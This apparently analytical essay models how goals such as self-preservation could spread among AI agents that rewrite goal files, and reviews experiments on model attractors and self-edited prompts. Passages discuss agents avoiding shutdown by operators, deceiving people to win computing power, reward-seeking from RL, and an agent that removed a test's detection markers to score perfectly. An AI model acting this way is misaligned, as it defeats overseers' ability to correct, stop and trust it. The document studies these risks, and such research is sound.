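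The channel is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank, a measure of the addition's size, varied by animal. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64.

Most of these results are not attraction in the narrower sense. Teachers that love cats or eagles tend to produce students that love the same animal, so the channel mainly preserves the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes closer to attraction. Its teachers preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, and some students ended up with a lasting preference for a related colour over the teacher's own. If students of different teachers converged on the same colour, that would be attraction. Training several generations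 of students, each taught by the one before, would be a good way to check. Preferences for colours and animals are much simpler than goals, so a goal such as self-preservation might not pass from teacher to student in the same way.

### Copied weights as a factor of attraction

The same numbers had very different effects on the Qwen and Llama students, which suggests a reply to the objection. Exact copying of weights gives agents the same interpretive biases, so it can make their reconstructions more uniform. This argument is an inference from cultural attraction theory and experiments like these, and no published source seems to make it about AI goals.

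Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that all learners share the same prior. Copies of one model with the same prompt come very close to meeting this assumption, while people's priors are only roughly alike. In the population that rewrites its files frequently, the line's frequency settles at 80% without selection. If half the agents instead ran a different model with the rates of gain and loss swapped, the biases would cancel out and the frequency would settle at 50%. Replacing the second model with copies of the first would bring it back to 80%.

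Shared biases also make it harder for agents to correct one another. Consulting ten predecessors instead of one helps only if their errors are independent, which they aren't if every copy of a model misreads the same phrase in the same way.

However, agents with the same weights can still have different goals. The weights give them the same probabilities for the same prompt, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the prompt can matter a great deal, as the wolf experiment shows. Agents that change their weights can diverge further. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, trained one small model in 60 separate runs on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The runs ended up with different personas, including one that claimed humanlike feelings and another that spoke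 as a Party loyalist. Zhong didn't test most of the design choices separately, so the cause is unclear. But the result suggests that a shared starting point won't keep self-modifying agents alike if small random differences early in training affect what they reward later.

The reply fails completely if training has fixed the goal in the weights so firmly that no prompt changes it. Copying the weights then copies the goal, and how common the goal becomes depends on which weights people and agents copy most. The reply also fails to explain how a line in a goal file spreads if a script duplicates the files and nobody ever edits them.

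Agents could still read an unedited file in a biased way, but the bias wouldn't build up. Suppose 30% of agents read a harmless line as an instruction to avoid shutdown. If every successor gets the original file, the share stays at 30%. Now suppose agents write their own reading into the successor's file, and 5% of those that inherit the explicit instruction soften it back to the harmless line. The share rises to 49.5% in the second generation and 62% in the third, and settles at about 86%. Cultural attraction therefore requires an agent's interpretation to affect what it passes on. An operator could prevent the build-up by giving every new agent the original file, even if all the agents had the same bias.

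### Where the shared biases come from

Claidière and colleagues allow that natural selection may have produced some factors of attraction. A bias that natural selection favoured because it helped people survive can later shape stories, pictures or tools through attraction, even if none of those leave more copies than their rivals.

Training could play a similar part for AI agents. In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, examines why some traits become more common during RL. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that raise or lower a trait's frequency. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours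 strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where reward-seeking can start very rare and come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

Staying in operation is thought to help with many tasks, so varied training might favour it for the same reason. This is an inference, and it would apply only if being stopped reduced the model's reward in training. If every training task ended on schedule whatever the model did, avoiding shutdown would not increase its reward.

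A trait can spread without being rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each shown with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but hardly any if they had been right a quarter of the time or less. The selection term of the Price equation, estimated at each step and added up, came within 0.033 of the measured change. They call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to an experiment in which a Soviet geneticist bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

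If answers that include plans to keep an agent running also tend to complete long tasks, the habit of making such plans could hitchhike in the same way. The trained model would then have a higher *a*, the rate at which agents add "stay in operation" to files that lack it. In that case, a selection term in training would have helped produce the transmission term among the agents.

The analogy with natural selection is imperfect, because answers don't have offspring. Soubki and colleagues add that the Price equation can't forecast a training run without further assumptions. Their simulation shows that reward can't spread a trait unless some answer already has it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines selection with a prior, meaning how likely a pattern of thought was before selection acted on it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*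 describes rich-get-richer effects in RL, which make a model's earlier training important. Some of the shared bias may therefore come from the text used in that training.

The effect of RL also seems to differ between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it can increase reward-seeking. They taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things, and then tested which the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. So the bias that copies of a model share has to be measured separately for each model.

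Selection in training and selection among deployed agents would call for different remedies. Suppose that training raises *a* from 0.05 to 0.2, while agents still lose the line 5% of the time. The share of agents with the line then settles at 80% instead of 50%, even if every agent leaves the same number of successors. Deleting the agents that have the line would lower this share only temporarily, because the others would keep adding it. Retraining the model to add the line less often would lower the share permanently, if agents switched to the new weights.

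## Is an agent that tests its own changes selecting among goals?

Something like selection can also happen inside a single agent. Before passing on its goal file, an agent can write several drafts, test each one, keep the best and delete the rest. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an existing system that works in roughly this way, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

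Imagine 1,000 agents, half of which have "stay in operation" in their files. Each agent writes ten drafts of its own file for a single successor, and each draft has a 5% chance of adding or dropping the line by mistake. The agent tests the drafts on long jobs that an interruption would spoil, so drafts with the line score higher, and it passes on the highest-scoring draft. An agent that has the line loses it only if all ten drafts drop it, which almost never happens. An agent without the line has a 40% chance that at least one draft contains it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In one generation, the line spreads from 50% of files to 70%.

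The line spread because each agent threw away nine out of ten drafts, and neither explanation fits this neatly. Every agent left exactly one successor, so its carriers couldn't have spread it by reproducing more. The agents also weren't inclined to write the line, since their mistakes were equally common in both directions.

The agents kept whichever draft scored best, so the line spread because it raised the score, not because they chose the goal itself. If the test jobs took only a minute, the line would make no difference to the score, and its share would stay at 50%. If drafts with the line scored worse, perhaps because they spent time on backups, its share would fall to 30% in a generation.

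By Bostrom's argument, an agent has reason to reject any change to its final goal, even one that scores well in its tests, so testing should mostly select among instrumental goals. But an agent that looks only at the score could replace its final goal without noticing.

### Guided variation and subjective selection

An agent that tests its own drafts closely resembles Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, where people improve a practice by trial and error and then pass it on. The people who learn the result don't prefer one version to another. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi contrast this with content bias, where individuals compare traits already in the population and prefer to adopt some of them. They count content bias as a form of selection because it changes how common a trait is without altering the trait.

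The two processes can involve the same test. In the table below, agents either write ten drafts of their own, as before, or read ten randomly chosen files from the previous generation and copy the best one exactly. In both cases, they pick one with the line if any of the ten has it.

| Generation | Own drafts, no files with the line at first | Existing files, none with the line at first | Own drafts, 1% with the line at first | Existing files, 1% with the line at first |
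|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 41% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 0% | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 79% | 0% | 79% | Nearly 100% |

Agents that compare existing files can't find a line that nobody has written, but once a few files contain it, it spreads faster and faster. Agents that write their own drafts can produce the line even if no file contains it, and agents that lack it acquire it at the same rate however common it is. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe this as the difference between content bias, which depends on the variation in the population, and guided variation, which doesn't.

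People often do both. Someone who wants rain might try a new ritual, or copy a neighbour's that seemed to work. The anthropologist Manvir Singh calls the combined process subjective selection, in which people make and keep whatever they think serves their goals. It is subjective because human psychology shapes both the goals and the judgement of what works, so a ritual with no effect on the weather can still spread. People in different societies have similar goals and find similar things convincing, so Singh expects some complex traditions to appear almost everywhere.

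Shamanism is one of Singh's main examples. In *The cultural evolution of shamanism* (2018), he argues that when people choose magic to heal the sick or bring rain, they favour magic that exploits their psychological biases, and that this produces specialists who deal with invisible beings to control uncertain events. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer objected that this account had no precise connection to models of cultural transmission and was most consistent with the idea of cognitive attractors. Singh replied that he had already used a note to connect it to such models, including cognitive attractors.

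The reply shows that the two frameworks are compatible, but not how much of the similarity between shamans comes from each process. A client who picks the most impressive of several healers is selecting among existing practices, while a healer who adds a trance to impress clients is changing the practice. If healers everywhere make the same change, Boyer's description fits well. Critics of Singh's later work have also complained that "subjective selection" could mean either one person's choice or a process across a whole population, and the same difficulty arises with an agent and its drafts.

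AI agents could converge in the way Singh describes if they share both their goals and their ways of judging drafts, as copies of one model doing similar jobs probably would. They might even all keep a line that is useless. For example, if they judge drafts by reading them instead of running them, a careful plan for avoiding shutdown may make a file look more thorough, and every agent may keep the plan for that reason.

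### When AIs design their successors

An agent that redesigns itself can change much more than one line. Harris models AIs whose successors may have little in common with them. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so Harris assumes that self-design never returns to an earlier program. The possible designs therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

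Each parent program *n* has a probability *Q*(*m*|*n*) of designing program *m*. This depends only on how the parent works, so people can't control it directly. But people do control the parent's fitness, *f*(*n*), which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants. If *y*(*n*, *t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, the next generation is:

*y*(*m*, *t* + 1) = Σₙ *Q*(*m*|*n*) *f*(*n*) *y*(*n*, *t*)

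If a parent wrote ten candidate successors, tested them and kept one, the writing, testing and choosing would all happen inside *Q*. The nine rejected candidates would never appear in the population.

Average fitness need not rise in this model. In Harris's simplest example, every program designs one successor, which can be less fit than its parent. People then have no better program to give the computing power to, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris notes that a capable AI might design something less fit than itself because a temporarily less fit design could be a necessary step towards a better one.

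A program's long-run success depends on the average factor by which its whole line of descent multiplies per generation, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. For example, program A might have a fitness of 2 while all its descendants have a fitness of 1, and program B might have a fitness of 1 while its descendants have 1.5. If the population starts with equal amounts of both, B's line is larger by the third generation, and its lead keeps growing. Selection then favours B because it designs better descendants, even though A was fitter at the start.

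Harris looks for conditions under which fitness does rise. The weaker condition, *η*-preservation, requires every program to have at least a probability *η* of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Average fitness can still keep going up and down, and its long-run geometric mean is guaranteed only to stay above *η* times the highest reachable fitness, *f*\*. If *η* is 1%, that guaranteed minimum is only 1% of *f*\*.

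The stronger condition, *η*-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that if *η*-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to *f*\*, and nearly all programs end up with fitness arbitrarily close to *f*\*.

Even a small *η* is enough. Suppose 99% of a program's offspring are inferior designs with a fitness of 1, which all their descendants inherit. The other 1% are locked copies of the parent, with a fitness of 2. The locked copies double every generation while the inferior designs only replace themselves, so the locked copies make up 56% of the population after seven more generations and more than 99% after fourteen.

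So selection needs some faithful copying, and those copies must themselves be copied faithfully, but most reproduction can be unfaithful. In the two-type model, a goal with a 10% advantage died out if its carriers lost it more than about 9% of the time, because every new generation of carriers faced the same risk. In Harris's model, a design faces that risk only until it produces a locked copy. Locked copies eventually take over the population, so a population that began by redesigning nearly all its members would end up copying its members instead, and the transmission term would shrink toward zero. Agents that rewrite every goal file never produce a locked copy, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

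The theorem concerns fitness, so a goal matters only if it affects fitness. If designs with and without the goal "stay in operation" can both reach maximum fitness, the theorem gives no reason to expect one to become more common than the other. Harris treats deception separately. If people allocate computing power partly on their own judgement, an AI might gain fitness from deceiving them as well as from being capable. Assuming that the two gains add up and that capability and deception evolve independently, both approach their highest reachable levels under *η*-locking with bounded fitness. A self-preservation goal that added to fitness in the same way should spread too.

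The result doesn't hold without an upper limit on fitness. A new design can be so much fitter that its offspring far outnumber all earlier locked copies in one generation, and most of those offspring may be useless. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of designs, so it doesn't cover agents that compile their files from those of several others.

### How much does search add?

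Lo and Zhao ask how fast a population adapts when its members can improve themselves. In their model, each member takes one of two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions lets members reproduce. A lineage that always took the same action would eventually die out. It grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members in proportion to how often each action works. If the first action works with probability *p* but a fraction *f* of the lineage takes it, the expected loss of growth per generation is:

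*R*(*f*) = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

In their numerical example, the first action used to work 40% of the time and now works 60% of the time. One member in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already uses the new proportion, and everyone else still uses the old one. The majority's loss, Δ, is 0.081, so the better-adapted lineage grows by about 8% per generation relative to the majority.

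| Process | How the population adapts | Long-run rate at which the loss shrinks | Rate in the example | Average generations until 1% of the loss remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better-adapted lineage outgrows the other | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Members also learn, and their successors inherit the improvement | −2 ln(1 − *λ*) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Members also try out variants of themselves before learning | −2 ln(1 − *λ*) + 2*G* | 0.82 | 6.2 |

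In each generation, learning closes a fraction *λ* (here 10%) of the remaining gap between the old behaviour and the best one. In a search, each of *n* variants closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a limit *ρ*, and an evaluator picks the best variant. The gain from search is *G* = E[−ln(1 − *ρU*)], where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. In the example, *ρ* is 0.5 and each member tries one variant.

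The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are fairly similar, but the Darwinian process takes more than six times as long, mostly because the better behaviour is rare at first. Selection has to multiply the few members that have it, and the expected delay grows like ln(1/*q*)/Δ, where *q* is their initial share. Each tenfold reduction in *q* adds about 28 generations, and if *q* is zero, selection can't begin. With inherited learning, the delay doesn't depend on *q* in this way because the other members can improve without being replaced.

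Lo and Zhao's ranking of long-run rates holds only if learning is effective enough, with *λ* above 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8% in the example. Below that, selection is eventually faster than learning alone, but a rare behaviour can still spread sooner through learning. With *λ* at 5%, learning would bring the loss down to 1% in about 45 generations, far fewer than the 145 needed by selection.

Most of the benefit of search in the example comes from biased change, even though search seems to be the part of the model that most resembles an agent selecting among drafts. An agent that tries a single variant has no alternatives to compare, but it still cuts the time from 22 generations to 6.2. Choosing among ten variants lowers the time further, to 3.9. A single variant helps so much because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, by an uncertain amount.

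Testing also takes resources, so an agent may not want many variants. Lo and Zhao measure the long-run resources needed to adapt as (1 + *cn*) divided by the adaptation rate, where *n* is the number of variants and *c* is the resources one variant takes relative to a round of learning. If each variant takes a tenth of the resources of a round of learning, generating three variants minimizes this measure in the example. An agent that cares only about adapting in as few generations as possible would generate as many variants as its resources allowed.

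### When the test rewards the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator whose target, *p̃*, is the wrong behaviour. Search and learning move the agent towards this target as quickly as they would have moved it towards the right one, and the agent improves by the evaluator's measure. More variants only get the agent to the wrong target sooner. The real loss settles at *R*(*p̃*).

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case of this. Its developers tested for hallucinated tool use, where an agent reports using a tool that it never used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect these false reports.

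In Lo and Zhao's model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct such a mistake. A lineage with the right behaviour reproduces more, whatever the evaluator's target, and the population's loss shrinks in the long run at the rate 2*R*(*p̃*). Correction can take much longer when the error is small, because the error then does less harm in each generation and the right lineage has less of an advantage. If the evaluator's target is 55% when the right figure is 60%, agents trying one variant at a time get close to the wrong target in about six generations. The right lineage then gains on them by only about 0.5% per generation, so starting from one member in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the target were 30%, it would need about 48.

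The correction also depends on some members keeping the right behaviour without following the evaluator. If all agents are copies of one model and judge their drafts in the same mistaken way, there may be no such members, and selection would then have no better behaviour to spread.

A test can promote self-preservation through a similar error. Developers might want agents that finish long jobs and accept shutdown, but measure only whether the jobs get finished. Agents would then keep drafts that avoid interruptions, including those by their operators. Only if operators noticed this resistance to shutdown could they withdraw the agents, which would be selection on real outcomes.

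### Which term does testing belong in?

The Price equation needs a population, and here one could count either agents or drafts. For an agent with one successor, let *z* be 1 if its own file contains the line and 0 if not. Let *d* be the share of its drafts with the line, and let *k* be 1 if the draft it keeps has the line and 0 if not. The change from agent to successor is then:

Δ*z* = *k* − *z* = (*d* − *z*) + (*k* − *d*)

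The first bracket is the bias in writing, and the second is the effect of choosing among the drafts. In the population of 1,000 agents, the first bracket averages zero because mistakes in the two directions cancel. The second averages about 0.20, which is the whole rise from 50% to 70%.

If we count agents, both brackets belong in the transmission term, because all agents leave the same number of successors. If we count drafts instead, the second bracket is entirely selection. The line appears in half of the 10,000 drafts but in 70% of the 1,000 that survive, and agents don't alter those drafts after choosing them.

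| Event | Counting agents | Counting drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tend to write the line into drafts | Transmission | Transmission |
| Agents keep the draft that tests best | Transmission | Selection |
| Agents edit the chosen draft before using it | Transmission | Transmission |
| Operators let some agents start more successors | Selection | Selection |

Harris in effect counts agents, and so do Lo and Zhao. In Harris's model, whatever a parent does to design its successor goes into *Q* and affects only the transmission term, while the allocation of computing power goes into the selection term. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection consists of differences in reproduction between lineages, while learning and search change what each lineage passes on.

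The choice among drafts is selection in more than name if the process repeats. In the scheme of Claidière and colleagues, selection requires reproduction. A draft can reproduce if the successor bases its ten drafts on it, while rejected drafts leave no descendants. The line would then keep spreading, from 70% of files to 82% and then 89%. If every successor ignored its file and wrote ten new drafts from scratch, each with a 5% chance of containing the line, the share would be 40% in every generation, and nothing would accumulate, just as when every agent derives a goal for itself.

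Counting agents is usually more informative for explaining why a goal is common among them, because it separates changes inside each agent from differences in how many successors agents leave. Tests that all the agents share then work as a factor of attraction, even though each agent uses them to select. In the example, if operators made carriers leave 10% fewer successors, the line would spread more slowly but still reach nearly every file. If they changed the tests so that the line no longer affected the score, its share would drift back towards 50%.

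## What have experiments with language models shown?

The earlier examples used illustrative rates for how often agents gain or lose the goal "stay in operation", and nobody seems to have measured these rates in a real population. But researchers have studied how language models change stories, conversations and their own system prompts when each output becomes the next input. Most of these experiments involve no selection, so any trend must come from how the models change the text they receive.

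### Chains of rewritten text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used the kind of chain that psychologists use to study iterated learning in people. A model received a text written by a human and produced a new one, which went to a fresh instance of the same model, and so on for 50 steps. Every instance in a chain received the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800 chains.

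Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. If there is an attractor, texts with very different scores at the start should end up with similar scores. Perez and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line for each property, model and instruction:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

Here *I* is the intercept and *s* is the slope. If every text keeps its original score, *s* is 1 and *I* is 0. If the final score doesn't depend on the initial one, *s* is 0. When *s* is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*). This point is the attractor's position, and the attractor's strength is 1 − *s*.

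The difficulty score roughly estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. Suppose, for example, that *I* is 9 and *s* is 0.25. After 50 steps, a text that starts at 20 ends at 14 on average, and one that starts at 8 ends at 11. Another 50 steps would bring them to 12.5 and 11.75. Both are approaching 9/(1 − 0.25), or 12, and the strength is 0.75 because each set of 50 steps removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to 12.

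Without selection, the two-type model has the same form, with *I* = *a* and *s* = 1 − *a* − *b*. Its attractor is at *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its strength is *a* + *b* per generation. But Perez and colleagues measure strength over 50 steps, so a high figure can come from a weak pull at each step. If all steps pull equally hard, a strength of 0.75 means each step removes only about 2.7% of the remaining distance to the attractor. By the earlier rule of thumb, selection could outweigh a bias of that size if carriers of a goal left more than about 3% fewer successors.

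Looser instructions led to stronger attraction. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened attraction when models rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Perez and colleagues got similar results with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions. If goal files behave in the same way, telling agents to write whatever a successor needs to know would allow stronger attraction than telling them to copy the old goals and update the dates.

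The attractors also depended on the model. For instance, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. The result of a single step was often a poor predictor of where a chain would end. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

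Perez and colleagues also compared two models with their earlier versions, which had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen attraction towards low toxicity and weaken attraction towards a particular level of difficulty, and it moved the attractors for length and difficulty. The two versions of each model differed only in their training, so this is fairly direct evidence that training is a factor of attraction.

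The measure works poorly when there is more than one attractor. With the two Llama models, the texts' positivity came to cluster around two values. If chains ended at either value regardless of where they began, the formula would place a single attractor between the two, where few texts would be. The formula would also fail to detect the situation in Henrich and Boyd's Moon example, where selection could decide which of two attractors prevails.

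### Conversations that end in the same place

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each one's output also becomes the other's input. In 2025, Anthropic described 200 such conversations in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. The copies could talk about anything for 30 turns. They nearly always moved quickly to consciousness and their own existence, then to profuse gratitude. By the end, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, an average of 96 times. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

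Neither copy left more successors than the other, so selection during the conversation can't explain the pattern. Models can evidently also converge on content that has no obvious use to them. In automated tests where Claude had a specific task or role, it still entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases, though discussing cosmic unity would have helped with few of those tasks.

The length of the conversation also mattered. When the copies could stop at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after some philosophy and thanks but before anything spiritual.

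One possible explanation is that each copy reflects the other's tendencies slightly more strongly, so a small bias grows. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem doesn't describe such a process, nor does it cover learners that can see the whole conversation so far, as each copy could.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether other models also have characteristic end points. Pairs of models, sometimes two copies of the same model, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' debates started in roughly the same region and then moved apart, with each model tending towards its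 own region.

Ko and Geiping measured how separate each model's region is by dividing the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest neighbouring model by the spread of its own replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they take any score above 1 as a sign of separation. That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each group, so the score is above 1 even if the groups share a centre. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. There is better evidence of separation in the debates themselves, since selected models returned to similar regions when the debates were repeated, and models still moved apart when neither side had a position to defend.

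When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Claude Haiku also often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners picked up this habit. All the models also moved off the line between the two end points, by roughly 80% of its length, so the result was more than a blend of two styles.

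The earlier example, in which two models had opposite biases and "stay in operation" settled at 50%, assumed that each model kept its own bias. If one model influenced the other more than it was influenced in return, the goal could settle closer to the share favored by the first model's bias, even if agents running the two models left equal numbers of successors.

However, goals may not change in the same way as style. Ko and Geiping also asked the models after each turn how strongly they supported the statement under debate, which is somewhat closer to asking about a goal. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality from either side, but Grok stayed strongly supportive, so two models could come to sound more alike while still disagreeing.

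### Models that rewrite their own system prompts

The experiment closest to agents with goal files is in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Six models released in 2024 and 2025 could edit their own system prompts, which started empty. A model read its current prompt, drafted a new version, and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It then either declared that no further change would help or adopted a draft and left the next version a message explaining the change. The next version went through the same steps. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions.

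Stroganov gave each model one of three instructions:

- **Freedom:** there was no assigned goal, and the model could do whatever it wanted with the tools, including nothing.
- **Happiness:** the model should create a happier version of itself.
- **Improvement:** the model should create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant.

There were 54 runs, three for each combination of model and instruction. The models differed greatly in how readily they adopted their own drafts and in whether they ever stopped. The table's last column comes from a separate test of the improvement runs. Stroganov had each model answer some of its own test questions under an old prompt and under the one that replaced it. The model, still using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order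 of the answers was swapped.

| Model | Drafts not adopted | Runs in which the model chose to stop | New prompt better / old prompt better / no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 9 of 9 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 9 of 9 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 43.8% | 2 of 9 | Not tested |
| Grok-4 | 18.1% | 6 of 9 | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8% | 4 of 9 | 3 / 8 / 7 |
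| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 1 of 9 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, so choosing among drafts could have contributed very little, and nearly all the change must have come from how it wrote them. Claude Opus adopted only 25 of 88, so choosing could have contributed more. Even so, the models' tests were weak, because they judged each draft on single conversations. In the 631 notes in which they explained or evaluated their changes, they never considered that a difference might be due to chance. GPT-5.1 kept adopting prompts that it later judged to be worse than the old ones.

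Stroganov had GPT-4o repeatedly try to improve a prompt, and in one run it was still making changes at version 101. In a typical step, about 30% of the distinct words in the prompt were new, but the length stayed at around 200 to 300 words, and the judge comparing the answers found no reliable difference between them. GPT-4o could have kept the old prompt word for word, but it kept rewriting it into something very similar, much as people retell Little Red Riding Hood in different words while keeping the story the same.

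Unlike the models that settled on one form, Gemini adopted a series of personas when it tried to become happier, each criticising the one before. In one run, a "Weaver" that enjoyed tying threads together was replaced by a "Gardener", which objected that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. The main personas came back every four or five versions. A population whose members all behaved like this could have very predictable goals without ever reaching an equilibrium.

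#### Shared values and where they came from

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and were already present in the first prompts the models wrote. Helpfulness appeared in most runs of every model except GPT-4o, which expressed it as a value in only four of its nine runs. Stroganov identified the values by having a language model break the first and last prompts of each run into separate statements and label the value that each expressed.

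Stroganov also compared final prompts by which of 14 groups of words they used, such as words about safety or creativity. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. Shuffling the models' names among the prompts gave about 0.49, so the resemblance within a model is very unlikely to be chance. But it is modest, because prompts from different models already shared nearly half of their groups.

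The overlap within a model could have arisen during the rewriting or existed beforehand. To find out which, Stroganov asked five of the models (Gemini was no longer available) about their values without any system prompt or editing. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers. The differences were small, from 0.03 for Grok to 0.17 for GPT-4o, partly because most answers mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 groups and so were hard to tell apart.

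These results are evidence of attraction towards values that training had already instilled. Companies had trained all six models to act as assistants, which could explain the values they share. Differences in training could explain what is distinctive about each model. Selection among agents can't explain either, because no version had more than one successor.

All 54 runs began with the same empty prompt, so the experiment doesn't test an important part of the attraction claim, that prompts with other values would have changed to these. Perez and colleagues' measure needs different starting points to estimate a slope. A model that wrote "be honest" once and then copied it faithfully would also end up with honesty in its last prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini rewrote their prompts heavily, which counts against that explanation for them, but Claude Opus stopped after one to three versions in most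 runs. In 22 of the 54 runs, words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) disappeared from one version to the next.

The instruction also affected how often the prompts mentioned the user. Averaged over the models, 99% did in the improvement runs, compared with 31% in the happiness runs. This is what one would expect from an ecological factor of attraction, and people who deploy agents can change such a factor without retraining the models.

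### Do the models write instrumental goals?

No model adopted power-seeking, deception or manipulation as a value under any of the three instructions. Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts from the freedom runs for words associated with domination, deception and power-seeking, and found none. A wider search didn't find "self-preserv", "acquire resources" or "resist shutdown" either. If agents added convergent instrumental goals whenever they could edit their own instructions, some trace of them should have appeared in these prompts.

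The absence is weaker evidence about agents with jobs to do. The models in the freedom runs had no assigned goal that self-preservation could serve, no threat of interruption and no budget to run out of. The searches for particular phrases would also have missed the line "stay in operation". Other researchers have found self-preserving behaviour when models have tasks to finish, though in only a small share of runs. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that every model it evaluated acted to survive in a simulated world with energy sources, without instructions to do so. It attributes this behaviour to the survival-oriented reasoning in human text, which would make the behaviour a product of training as well.

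Competition can also change what agents write. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents built on six models bid against each other for work and revised their strategies after each round. They drifted towards deception, even in settings where honest strategies could succeed. Unlike Stroganov's agents, they were competing for a reward. Given this difference, a shared training bias that appears when the environment rewards nothing else seems to explain Stroganov's result better than a general tendency of models to make themselves more honest.

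All of this evidence about self-written prompts concerns stated values, and an agent may not act on what it writes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with an agent whose self-description called it careful and aware of uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this description with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. The agent kept much of its decisive style, so its answers fitted the restored description poorly. Counting the files that contain a goal could therefore overstate or understate how many agents act on it. Agents might all have "stay in operation" in their files and ignore it, or they might keep acting on it because of their memories after an operator has deleted it from every file.

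### Adding selection

An experiment can show the relative importance of attraction and selection only if both are present, or if it compares populations that differ in one of them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), users choose a model and an attitude for their agent, and those whose agents do badly tend to copy the choices of more successful users. The copies are exact, apart from a 0.25% chance that the model or the attitude changes at random. Selection can therefore spread an attitude in this experiment, but attraction in the narrower sense is absent.

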